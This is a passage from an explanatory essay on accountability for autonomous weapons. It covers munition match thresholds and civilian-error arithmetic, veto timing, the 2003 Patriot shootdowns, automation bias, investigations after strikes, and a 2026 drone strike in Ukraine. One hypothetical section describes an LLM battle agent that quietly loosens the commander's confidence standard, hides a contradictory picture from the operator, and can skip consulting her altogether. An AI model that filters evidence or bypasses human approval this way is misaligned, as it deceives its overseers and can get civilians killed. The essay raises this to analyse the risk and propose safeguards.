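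With the looser threshold, the software nominates 9 of the 10 military trucks as targets, on average. It also nominates 2% of the 190 civilian vehicles, or 3.8. So 9 out of 12.8 nominations are correct, which is 70%. The table shows the same calculation for both thresholds, and for a day when only 2 of the 200 vehicles are military.

| Threshold | Military trucks among 200 vehicles | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share correct |
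|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 10 | 9 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Stricter | 10 | 7 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Looser | 2 | 1.8 | 3.96 | 31% |
| Stricter | 2 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 78% |

These figures count nominations before applying the cap, which limits the munition to two engagements. If it attacks the first two vehicles it nominates, and they turn up in random order, the looser threshold on the busier military day gives a roughly even chance that at least one strike hits a civilian vehicle. With the stricter threshold, the chance is about one in ten.

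The stricter threshold misses more fuel trucks, but that hardly matters that day because the software still nominates seven trucks and there are only two charges. A commander who chose the looser threshold would find it hard to argue that she had minimised civilian harm. The looser threshold makes more sense when a miss is very dangerous, as it is for a ship under attack by cruise missiles. Failing to detect one missile in ten is bad, but failing to detect three in ten could be fatal.

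Shortening the munition's search from 40 minutes to 20, by contrast, cuts both correct and wrong nominations by about half, because about half as many vehicles pass. The share that is correct stays at 70%. A shorter mission helps because it exposes fewer civilians and the traffic estimate is fresher, but it doesn't make the software better at telling trucks apart.

The engineers answer for measuring the error rates properly, stating the conditions in which they hold, and giving them to the commander's staff in a usable form. The commander answers for relying on those rates in that place and at that threshold. The intelligence staff answer for their estimate of the traffic. If they reported 10 military trucks on good evidence and there were only 2, the commander may still have made a reasonable decision, because the law judges her on the information reasonably available to her at the time.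 If she never asked for an estimate, she can't defend her decision by citing the 90% detection rate.

*Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) notes that commanders can assess a system's reliability and request its technical specifications before they deploy it, while operators often have little control once it is running. It also reports arguments that commanders should be punished if they fail to set appropriate limits and unlawful harm results.

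A confidence score that the commander may see on a screen can badly mislead her. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That score measures how well the object fits the software's learned model. In fog the software might take every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy can fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The score is therefore a different measure from the 95% in the table, which is the share of nominated vehicles that really are military. That share holds only while the error rates and the traffic estimate remain accurate.

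### Writing the commander's decision down

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders record their decisions in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would similarly set out her intentions and limits while she has time to think, to cover a period when the weapon may act too fast for her to keep up or be out of contact.

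The directive would describe the weapon and its operating conditions, the missions it may carry out, the applicable legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer answers for from those the commander authorised, and specify what the weapon must record for later review. For the fuel trucks, it might state that the commander chose the stricter threshold because she expected 10 military trucks among 200 vehicles, and that she wanted no strikes near the bus stops. An investigator could then compare her reasons with what she knew.

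A commander has to understand the settings as well as sign them. In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts over time. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, who would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. In these scenarios, they would slow down fast engagements until they could follow each decision, and speed up long patrols so that they stayed attentive. Devitt holds that a commander could not be morally responsible for the result if she had been coerced, or if someone had given her only part of the information to get her approval.

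Preparing such a directive takes time, and the crew in the example may have only an hour. Devitt says the first directive for a weapon would be laborious, but armed forces would then build up a library and update it. A library would help staff describe the weapon and its known weaknesses, but it would help less with the traffic, which they must estimate afresh for each mission. A template could also make it easier to sign without thinking, and Devitt herself worries about decisions becoming a "box ticking ritual".

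The medical precedent is also weaker than it sounds. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very difficult. She replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions and will not reconsider what the commander authorised. This is a good reply for a weapon that searches a small area for one kind of target, but it doesn't help if the traffic on the road changes while the munition is following its instructions. Her chapter proposes a method but reports no trial of it.

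### Delegating an intention instead of a list of limits

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrow Devitt's phrase for something looser. They start from mission command, a practice in which a superior explains what a mission must achieve and lets subordinates decide how. In their version, a machine would receive the commander's intent and act independently within bounds. They argue that constant supervision is unrealistic when an enemy is jamming radio links, and that it wastes the speed that makes armies want autonomous systems.

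In an invented example, an unarmed ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to stay concealed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report back, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

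The decision seems sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming for a weapon. Suppose the munition loses its link and then finds a fuel truck 300 metres outside its search area. The commander's broad intent was to cut off the enemy's fuel, so the munition might treat the boundary as one it could relax. But she may have drawn the boundary there because a village begins on the other side. If she approves the strike afterwards, it is also unclear whether she decided on it or merely accepted it. The American directive is stricter, because it requires the weapon to stop or ask an operator at such limits.

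Machines also may not be able to follow an intention at all. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* holds that such systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. An earlier assessment of mission command for armed robots gave a mixed answer on this point. Hepworth and colleagues change that answer to "yes", but largely on the basis of a fictional story they wrote, in which the machine understands its orders.

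The two proposals also place accountability differently. Devitt wants to tie each use of force to specific people, and suggests that higher commanders should understand the directives under them and accept ultimate responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues keep ultimate authority with the human commander, but rely more on the training, norms and controls of the whole unit. Armies do work that way, but an investigator who wants to know why a munition crossed a boundary must be able to identify the person who set it and find a record of whether it was binding. For weapons, commanders should therefore treat the area, time limit and engagement cap as fixed, and keep any discretion about how to search within those limits.

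### Can a commander consent to what she cannot foresee?

Critics of advance decisions object that moral responsibility usually requires that a person could reasonably foresee the consequences of a decision. The commander didn't know that a milk tanker would reach the crossroads in minute 31, so her approval before launch can't have been an informed decision to strike it. On this view, the directive makes her look responsible for something she never decided.

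The best reply is that the commander only needs to foresee the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is, not the particular tanker. An artillery officer doesn't know who will be standing where a shell lands, but still answers for firing at a town. If the commander had the figures in the table and chose the looser threshold, she knew that about three in ten nominations would be civilian vehicles. The tanker was then one instance of a risk she had accepted.

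This reply works for risks that someone has identified and estimated, but not for errors that nobody imagined, such as software that has learned to look for dust. The commander can't consent to an error like that, but she can know that untested conditions sometimes produce them. Scharre suggests judging an autonomous weapon by how much damage it could do before a person can intervene, on the assumption that it will sometimes fail. The commander can reduce that damage by choosing a smaller area and allowing one engagement instead of two, and she shouldn't launch if the worst case is still unacceptable.

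The commander's responsibility also depends on what others told her. If the engineers knew about the dust and left it out of their report, much of the responsibility moves back to them, because the weapon she launched differed from the one they had described. If they reported it and she still sent the munition down an unpaved farm road in August, she answers for that choice, even though she never saw the tanker.

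## What can people still decide during an engagement, and who answers for that?

The commander chooses the fuel-truck munition's settings before launch. Once it is in the air, the operator is usually the last person who can prevent a strike. Whether she can do so in practice depends on what the munition does if it receives nothing from her, how much time she has, and what her screen shows.

### Four arrangements

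Engineers and officials often describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) points out that the difference between "on" and "out of" is one of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area, but the gun reacts so much faster than she does that she can hardly supervise it. It is more useful to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

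| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What she can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| She approves each strike | No strike | Each approval, as far as she could check the target |
| She can veto a strike | The strike goes ahead | Not stopping a strike that she had time and reason to stop |
| She watches but cannot act in time | The strike goes ahead | Reporting what she saw, and trying to prevent the next strike |
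| She has no link | The strike goes ahead, unless engineers made the munition abort | Nothing about the strike itself |

The US Army's Patriot system lets operators either approve or veto fire, depending on the mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system over more than 35 years, explains the difference in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". A buyer could not tell from that phrase whether the operator would be approving fire or vetoing it.

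The arrangement can also change during a mission. The fuel-truck munition might start with an operator able to veto its attack, then lose its link behind a hill. If the commander expected jamming and launched anyway, she answers for letting it continue alone, and the engineers answer for whether it then aborts, as the American directive requires.

It is fair to blame a supervisor only for what she could have known and changed in the time available. Some machine errors are practically impossible for a user to detect, and Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, considers it unreasonable to hold the user responsible for the resulting harm. A supervisor who isn't to blame may still have to explain what she did. This standard also doesn't excuse an operator who left her post, or an officer who gave a supervisor a job that nobody could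 do.

### Is there time for a veto?

A veto works only if

link delay + checking + deciding + abort < time to impact.

The link delay is the time the munition's picture takes to reach the operator. The abort time is the time her abort command takes to reach the munition and take effect. In an invented example, the munition selects a truck and will hit it 20 seconds later. The picture takes 3 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 8 seconds to check it and 2 to decide, and the abort takes 1 second. The total is 14 seconds, so she has 6 seconds to spare.

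Now suppose she is supervising two munitions and each selects a truck at the same moment. Both pictures arrive after 3 seconds, but she has to deal with them one at a time, which takes 3 + (8 + 2) + (8 + 2) + 1 = 24 seconds. (The command about one truck can travel while she checks the other, so only the last command's travel time adds to the total.) Her veto over the truck she checks last would take effect 4 seconds after the impact, so it is nominal, even though the button is still on her screen.

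Even with a single alert, the average check time can hide the same problem. If the check usually takes 8 seconds but sometimes takes 15, a slow check brings the total to 21 seconds and she is too late. The slow checks are likely to be the difficult cases, where her judgement matters most.

The operator controls only the checking and deciding, and other people's choices limit both. Engineers determine the link delay and the quality of the picture, and the commander decides how many munitions one person supervises. If the munitions circled for another 10 seconds before diving, the operator would have 30 seconds and could check both trucks. Engineers could also make the munitions abort unless she approves the attack, rather than attack unless she vetoes it. Some fuel trucks would then escape, which is a minor loss on a road that civilians use, but a ship under missile attack can't wait for approval.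 ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the armed forces have fielded a system. The number of munitions per operator is an exception, and an officer who doubles it is responsible for leaving the operator too little time to use her veto.

The calculation also assumes that the operator is looking at the screen when the alert arrives. The American general Michael Vane asked in 2004 how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked because Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft the year before.

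### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was starting to descend towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired a missile in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

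The RAF's board of inquiry had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the board's findings and lists eight contributory factors. We can use those findings to identify which factors the crew could have changed before firing, although the board did not ask that question itself.

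| Factor | What the board found | Could the crew have changed it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them | No |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to prevent self-defence fire at a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Partly, by waiting |
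| Isolation from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Perhaps, by asking over a radio relay |
| Battery's identification procedures | Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | No |
| Tornado's transponder | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | No |
| Air routes | The people who planned them had not allowed for the Patriots' positions | No |
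| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without a working transponder | No |

The crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to stop the engagement, but almost everything they could see supported firing. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Someone had chosen those criteria well before the engagement, as with the munition's match threshold. The crew members were fully trained, but mainly on generic threats, with little training on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms.

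The battery crew could query the Tornado's encrypted transponder mode, but a power failure had probably silenced it, and the cockpit did not display every such failure. The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, which could have provided another check. Headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The board thought that with this wider picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

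The crew could also have delayed firing, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But doctrine required them to fire without delay, and waiting would have been fatal if the aircraft had really been a missile. It would be hard to blame them for not taking that risk.

### Where the investigators placed the cause

US Central Command, which directed the war, put more weight on the failure of the British aircraft's transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that this failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. It found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody had been charged or disciplined. The British junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no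 single cause was to blame.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It attributed the friendly-fire incidents to complex chains of failure and identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. Third, the Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack.

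In the Iraq war, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, about 4,000 for every missile that the Patriots engaged. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software misjudged very few aircraft.

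*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that the Army and Raytheon developed the Patriot's software in a fixed sequence that left little room for operators' feedback until changes had become too expensive. It also cites Scharre's finding that operational testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The developers did not correct the problem, and the Army did not include it in operators' training. These omissions matter more for accountability than the broken transponder, because people in the programme knew of a weakness that the crew did not know about.

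The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. *Machine Failing* objects that even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to override the system. The objection is strong if "control" means only another button. The crew in Kuwait already decided whether to fire, but had no reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. More control would have helped them if it had come with a link to headquarters, a warning about the known fault and permission to wait.

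### Had anyone passed on the lesson?

On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Army had changed its procedures in the meantime. According to Hawley, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready, which was meant to give commanders a second look. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, who ran the engagement from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. He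 either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush. Hawley believes the interceptor then searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the Hornet instead.

Central Command's account, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's in saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Operators at two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the Hornet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The published summary did not explain why they all made this mistake. If Hawley is right, the tactical director never decided to fire, and the second look that was supposed to protect aircraft set off the launch.

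Someone did pass on a lesson within days, but it was a rule about launchers. A narrower fix to the anti-radiation missile criteria would not have saved the Hornet either, because the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. The more general lesson was that the screen could be wrong and crews needed an independent way to check it. A second battery is a poor check. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, so two batteries that agreed might have been showing the same error.

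Formal investigations were too slow to help. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, partly because American technical data was hard to get in a format British systems could use. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the Hornet. The Army might have learned sooner from Hawley, who had warned about using the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war, and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Years later, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything".

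After a Patriot shot down the Hornet, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to engage, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised a shot. That protected aircraft, but Hawley considers that it took the Patriot out of the fight, because approval often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows. The Army later made less drastic changes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and software that identifies aircraft better. Trainees also learned to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. The problem isn't confined to the Army or the Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during operations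 against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some systemic.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. A crew that accepted every alarm during a heavy missile attack would usually be right, but the same habit becomes dangerous when thousands of friendly aircraft are overhead. People can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and ignore a machine that performs better than they do.

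Training does not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Hawley blames the Army's habits more than individual crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced crews' experience and training while telling them to trust the Patriot, and the remaining training was mostly rote drills. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

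Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to such advice in a military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with the aircraft's features partly or completely obscured.

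In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time. They were more likely to switch when the task was harder, and less likely if they had done well in practice. They followed humans more often than AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed AI more often when the adviser was still in testing.

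People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. This suggests that a short introduction to a new system could make a crew too trusting. However, the researchers did not assign familiarity at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

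The 29% includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not a rate of automation bias. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that they are a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would do such a job, but members of a Patriot crew have months of training and may believe a missile is about to kill them. Participants also formed an opinion before they saw the advice, whereas the crew in Kuwait saw the machine's classification at the start. The experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, and many more people have used AI since then.

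### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

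The investigation into how the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner fits the pattern. According to *Machine Failing*, the 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis system. Yet the system may have misled the crew. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. An alert about the change could have prevented the confusion.

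The Patriot cases fit less well. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the Hornet case because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, and the pilot's father said he did not hold the crews responsible. The blame didn't pass to anyone more senior either. The British summary criticises the classification criteria without identifying who chose them. Accountability requires protecting operators from unfair blame, but it also requires someone else to explain the choices that misled them.

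Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He argues that in close combat on the ground, AI should flag contradictions in the evidence but a person should make the lethal decision.

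Taking responsibility does not prove that he deserved blame. He was accountable because he had the authority to decide and could explain what he had relied on. The operator of the fuel-truck munition can take responsibility in the same way only if she really checks the target before approving the strike. If she had no time to examine the truck, an army that expects her to accept responsibility for the strike is using her as a crumple zone.

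### When the system changes its own plan

Each of the four arrangements assumes that the operator knows roughly what the machine is trying to do, which is doubtful if the machine can revise its plan during the mission. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. The paper focuses mainly on agents that combine intelligence from many sensors and help manage a battle. These agents may never fire a weapon, but they influence which target a person or weapon attacks.

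She notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril, has such an agent at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). The Pentagon has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

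Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful but also weaken human control. An agent takes the initiative, for example by sending a drone for another look without asking anyone. It interprets messy evidence and the commander's own instructions. It sets its own intermediate goals and reorders them as the situation changes. It also remembers earlier observations, so it may treat two trucks differently even though they look the same to the operator.

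Suppose an agent is directing the fuel-truck munition and several camera drones. The commander has asked for high confidence before any strike. The agent recalls that tree shade changed a truck's apparent colour that morning, so it accepts a weaker match. It then shows the operator two clear pictures and asks for approval, leaving out a third in which the truck looks like a milk tanker. The operator has a minute to decide, far more than the 14 seconds she needs, but she can't know that the agent relaxed the standard or that there was a third picture.

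An agent that decides when to consult a person can also decide not to. The operator would then get no alert, so the time available for a veto would not matter. This is a larger change than a faster weapon, because the agent controls both what she sees and whether she sees anything.

Davidovic concludes that AI agents of this kind cannot meet the UN draft's standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" when they combine data or manage battles in lethal operations. She considers three replies. People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but its changing goals and memory can take the result too far from what they intended. People could monitor it in real time, but she thinks only another AI system could follow so many decisions, and the human would then be supervising that system instead of the agent. A person could make the final decision, but would base it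 on evidence the agent had selected. She compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld his alibi. The officer's conduct mostly explains the wrongful charge.

The comparison is persuasive, but it may also count against human staff, who have always selected evidence for commanders. A commander can question an intelligence officer, though, and the officer can lose their career for hiding the third picture. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but nobody can discipline it, and its explanation may not describe how it reached its choice. The case against agents therefore depends more on whether a person answers for filtering the evidence than on who filters it. Davidovic's argument is also conceptual and doesn't include a test of an agent against a human staff. An agent with a narrow task might leave an operator better informed than a tired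 analyst would.

She regards a ban as unrealistic and proposes better testing, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and safeguards that do not depend on the language model's interpretation. Ordinary software outside the agent could enforce the munition's search area, its match threshold and the rule that every strike needs approval. It could also send the operator every picture of the chosen truck, including those the agent considered irrelevant. Engineers would answer for ensuring that the agent could not change those limits. A commander who let the agent change them during the mission would answer for that permission, even if the operator approved the strike.

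## Who must find out what happened after an attack?

In minute 31, the fuel-truck munition strikes a tanker that nobody in the army chose. No pilot or gunner can describe what they aimed at, so the army has to reconstruct what happened. It normally assesses the damage, files an incident report, conducts a preliminary inquiry and then a fuller investigation, and corrects the weapon's settings or design.

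### From damage assessment to correction

Intelligence staff usually assess the damage after an attack, mainly to find out whether their forces need to strike again. When a pilot has bombed a truck she picked out herself, they can concentrate on whether it still drives. When an autonomous munition has struck, they also have to establish what the vehicle was, and a burned-out fuel truck can look much like a burned-out milk tanker. They therefore need the picture the munition took before it struck as well as a drone's picture of the wreck.

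If the tanker may have been civilian, the commander should send an incident report to her superiors. She should also report faults that hurt nobody, such as a munition straying outside its search area, since the same fault could kill someone on the next mission. She often decides whether to report, even though she also drew the search area.

A superior then appoints an officer to carry out a preliminary inquiry. That officer secures the data and the wreckage, speaks to the crew, and considers with a legal adviser whether there is reason to suspect a crime. If there is, the case should go to military police and prosecutors, and the commander should have no power to stop it. If not, administrative investigators can still examine which procedure failed, whether someone deserves a reprimand and whether the state should pay the dairy. The order matters because many legal systems restrict prosecutors'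 use of statements that an officer had to give to an administrative inquiry.

The commander can change the weapon's settings the same afternoon, but changing its design takes engineers and, if the change is significant, a new legal review. Neither correction should wait for a verdict, because an army could launch hundreds of munitions with the same fault during an inquiry as slow as those into the Patriot incidents. A higher commander should therefore be able to suspend one software version, or bar its use on certain roads, based on the preliminary inquiry.

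### What the law requires

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require an official inquiry whenever a guard kills or seriously injures a prisoner of war. They do not automatically require one when an attack kills civilians. The main duty they place on states is to search for people alleged to have committed or ordered grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of people the conventions protect, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. States must also suppress lesser violations, but can largely choose how.

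Additional Protocol I adds deliberate attacks on civilians to the list of grave breaches. It also requires commanders to report violations by people under their control and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

These duties are poorly suited to autonomous weapons because they depend on someone suspecting a violation. If a soldier shoots the driver of a milk tanker, an investigator will soon ask whether the shooting was intentional. But the commander can attribute a death caused by the munition to a technical error, and it may not be investigated further.

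In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a legal research institute, published *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law). According to the guidelines, international law contains little detail on how to investigate in an armed conflict, and states go about it very differently. The guidelines cover administrative as well as criminal investigations, so an apparent accident can still be investigated. They call for investigators to be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, but do not bind states. Human rights law can impose a stricter duty to investigate deaths, though states dispute how far it applies to fighting abroad.

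A state has to prepare for an investigation before it fields the weapon. *Holding autonomy to account* (2021), a University of Queensland post on legal standards for autonomous weapons, argues that a state must assess whether the weapon can create records good enough for investigating violations. The post leaves open whether those records must support a criminal case or need only show who initiated the weapon's behaviour.

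The protocol also provides for an international commission to establish the facts of alleged serious violations. According to the University of Queensland post, the commission could examine how a state carried out its legal review, which the ministry otherwise keeps internal. A state that violated the law may then have to pay compensation, whether or not a court convicts anyone. But the commission needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019. The commission also can't publish its findings unless all parties to the conflict ask it to.

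### Who should not run the inquiry

A weapon's design or its settings may cause a wrong strike, and the people who know most about each have a reason to blame the other. A commander who chose a looser match threshold would prefer to find that the software was faulty, while the company that wrote the software would prefer to find that she sent the weapon down a road it wasn't designed for. If either runs the inquiry, they may find true facts but stop looking too soon.

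The American findings on the Tornado emphasized the British transponder. A reader who had only those findings would have learned much less about what the U.S. Army needed to fix than one who also had the British findings.

Full independence isn't possible at every step. The first assessors will usually come from the commander's own staff, because nobody else can look at the wreck in time, but they can send all the original pictures to someone outside her chain of command before anyone selects any. An officer who didn't help plan the mission and doesn't answer to her should carry out the preliminary inquiry. A fuller investigation should also be independent of the office that approved the weapon. The engineers have to help, since few outsiders will understand the code, but they should act as witnesses and not decide which data the investigators see.

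### "Why did this version do that?"

Investigators can ask a soldier why he fired. With an autonomous munition, they can instead run the same software in the same situation again, which is impossible with a soldier. To do this, they need the exact software version, the mission settings and what the sensor recorded.

Suppose the munition gave the milk tanker a score of 0.83 and the threshold was 0.80. This shows that the software followed its rule, but not why it scored the tanker so high. The investigators edit the dust out of the picture and rerun the software. If the score falls to 0.55, dust probably mattered, and they can check how many of the fuel trucks in the training images were dusty. They also run the previous version on the original picture. If that version gives 0.60, the latest update probably introduced the fault, and whoever signed it off has to explain which tests they relied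 on.

According to the University of Queensland post, engineers can trace outputs back to inputs in some neural networks but not in others. Investigators can test how either kind behaves by running the software again. This doesn't work if the software was still learning during the mission and nobody saved the version used in the strike.

A soldier's mistake is often his alone, but every munition with the same software shares the same fault. Investigators therefore also have to examine strikes that nobody complained about, because an inquiry into a single strike can't show that the weapon makes mistakes more often than expected. Suppose tests suggest that 5% of strikes will hit civilian vehicles. Over 40 strikes the army should expect two such mistakes, and an inquiry into either one might reasonably conclude that it was a known risk. If investigators find six, the 5% figure is probably too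 low for the roads where the strikes took place, since six or more would occur by chance only about once in 70 series of 40 strikes.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports. The explosion killed two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

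The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas that had struck the city, and concluded that the drones had chosen their final targets without a human operator. The New York Times published their findings on 24 August. Other outlets mostly retold that article, so their reports add little evidence. Readers can use one of the fullest retellings, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), to separate what the investigators found from what they inferred.

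| What the Ukrainian side reported finding | What it inferred | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drone or approving its target | Little, because the two observations support each other |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars | The minicomputer made the targeting decision | What it was doing in the last seconds of this flight |
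| Unencrypted images of the terrain | The drone could use them to stay on course | Who planned the route, and whether they knew the building's height |
| Readable code showing which kinds of objects to attack, reportedly including propane tanks | An operator chose the petrol station, and the drone was to choose the final target there | What the operator's orders were, and whether the drone had selected a tank before it hit the wall |

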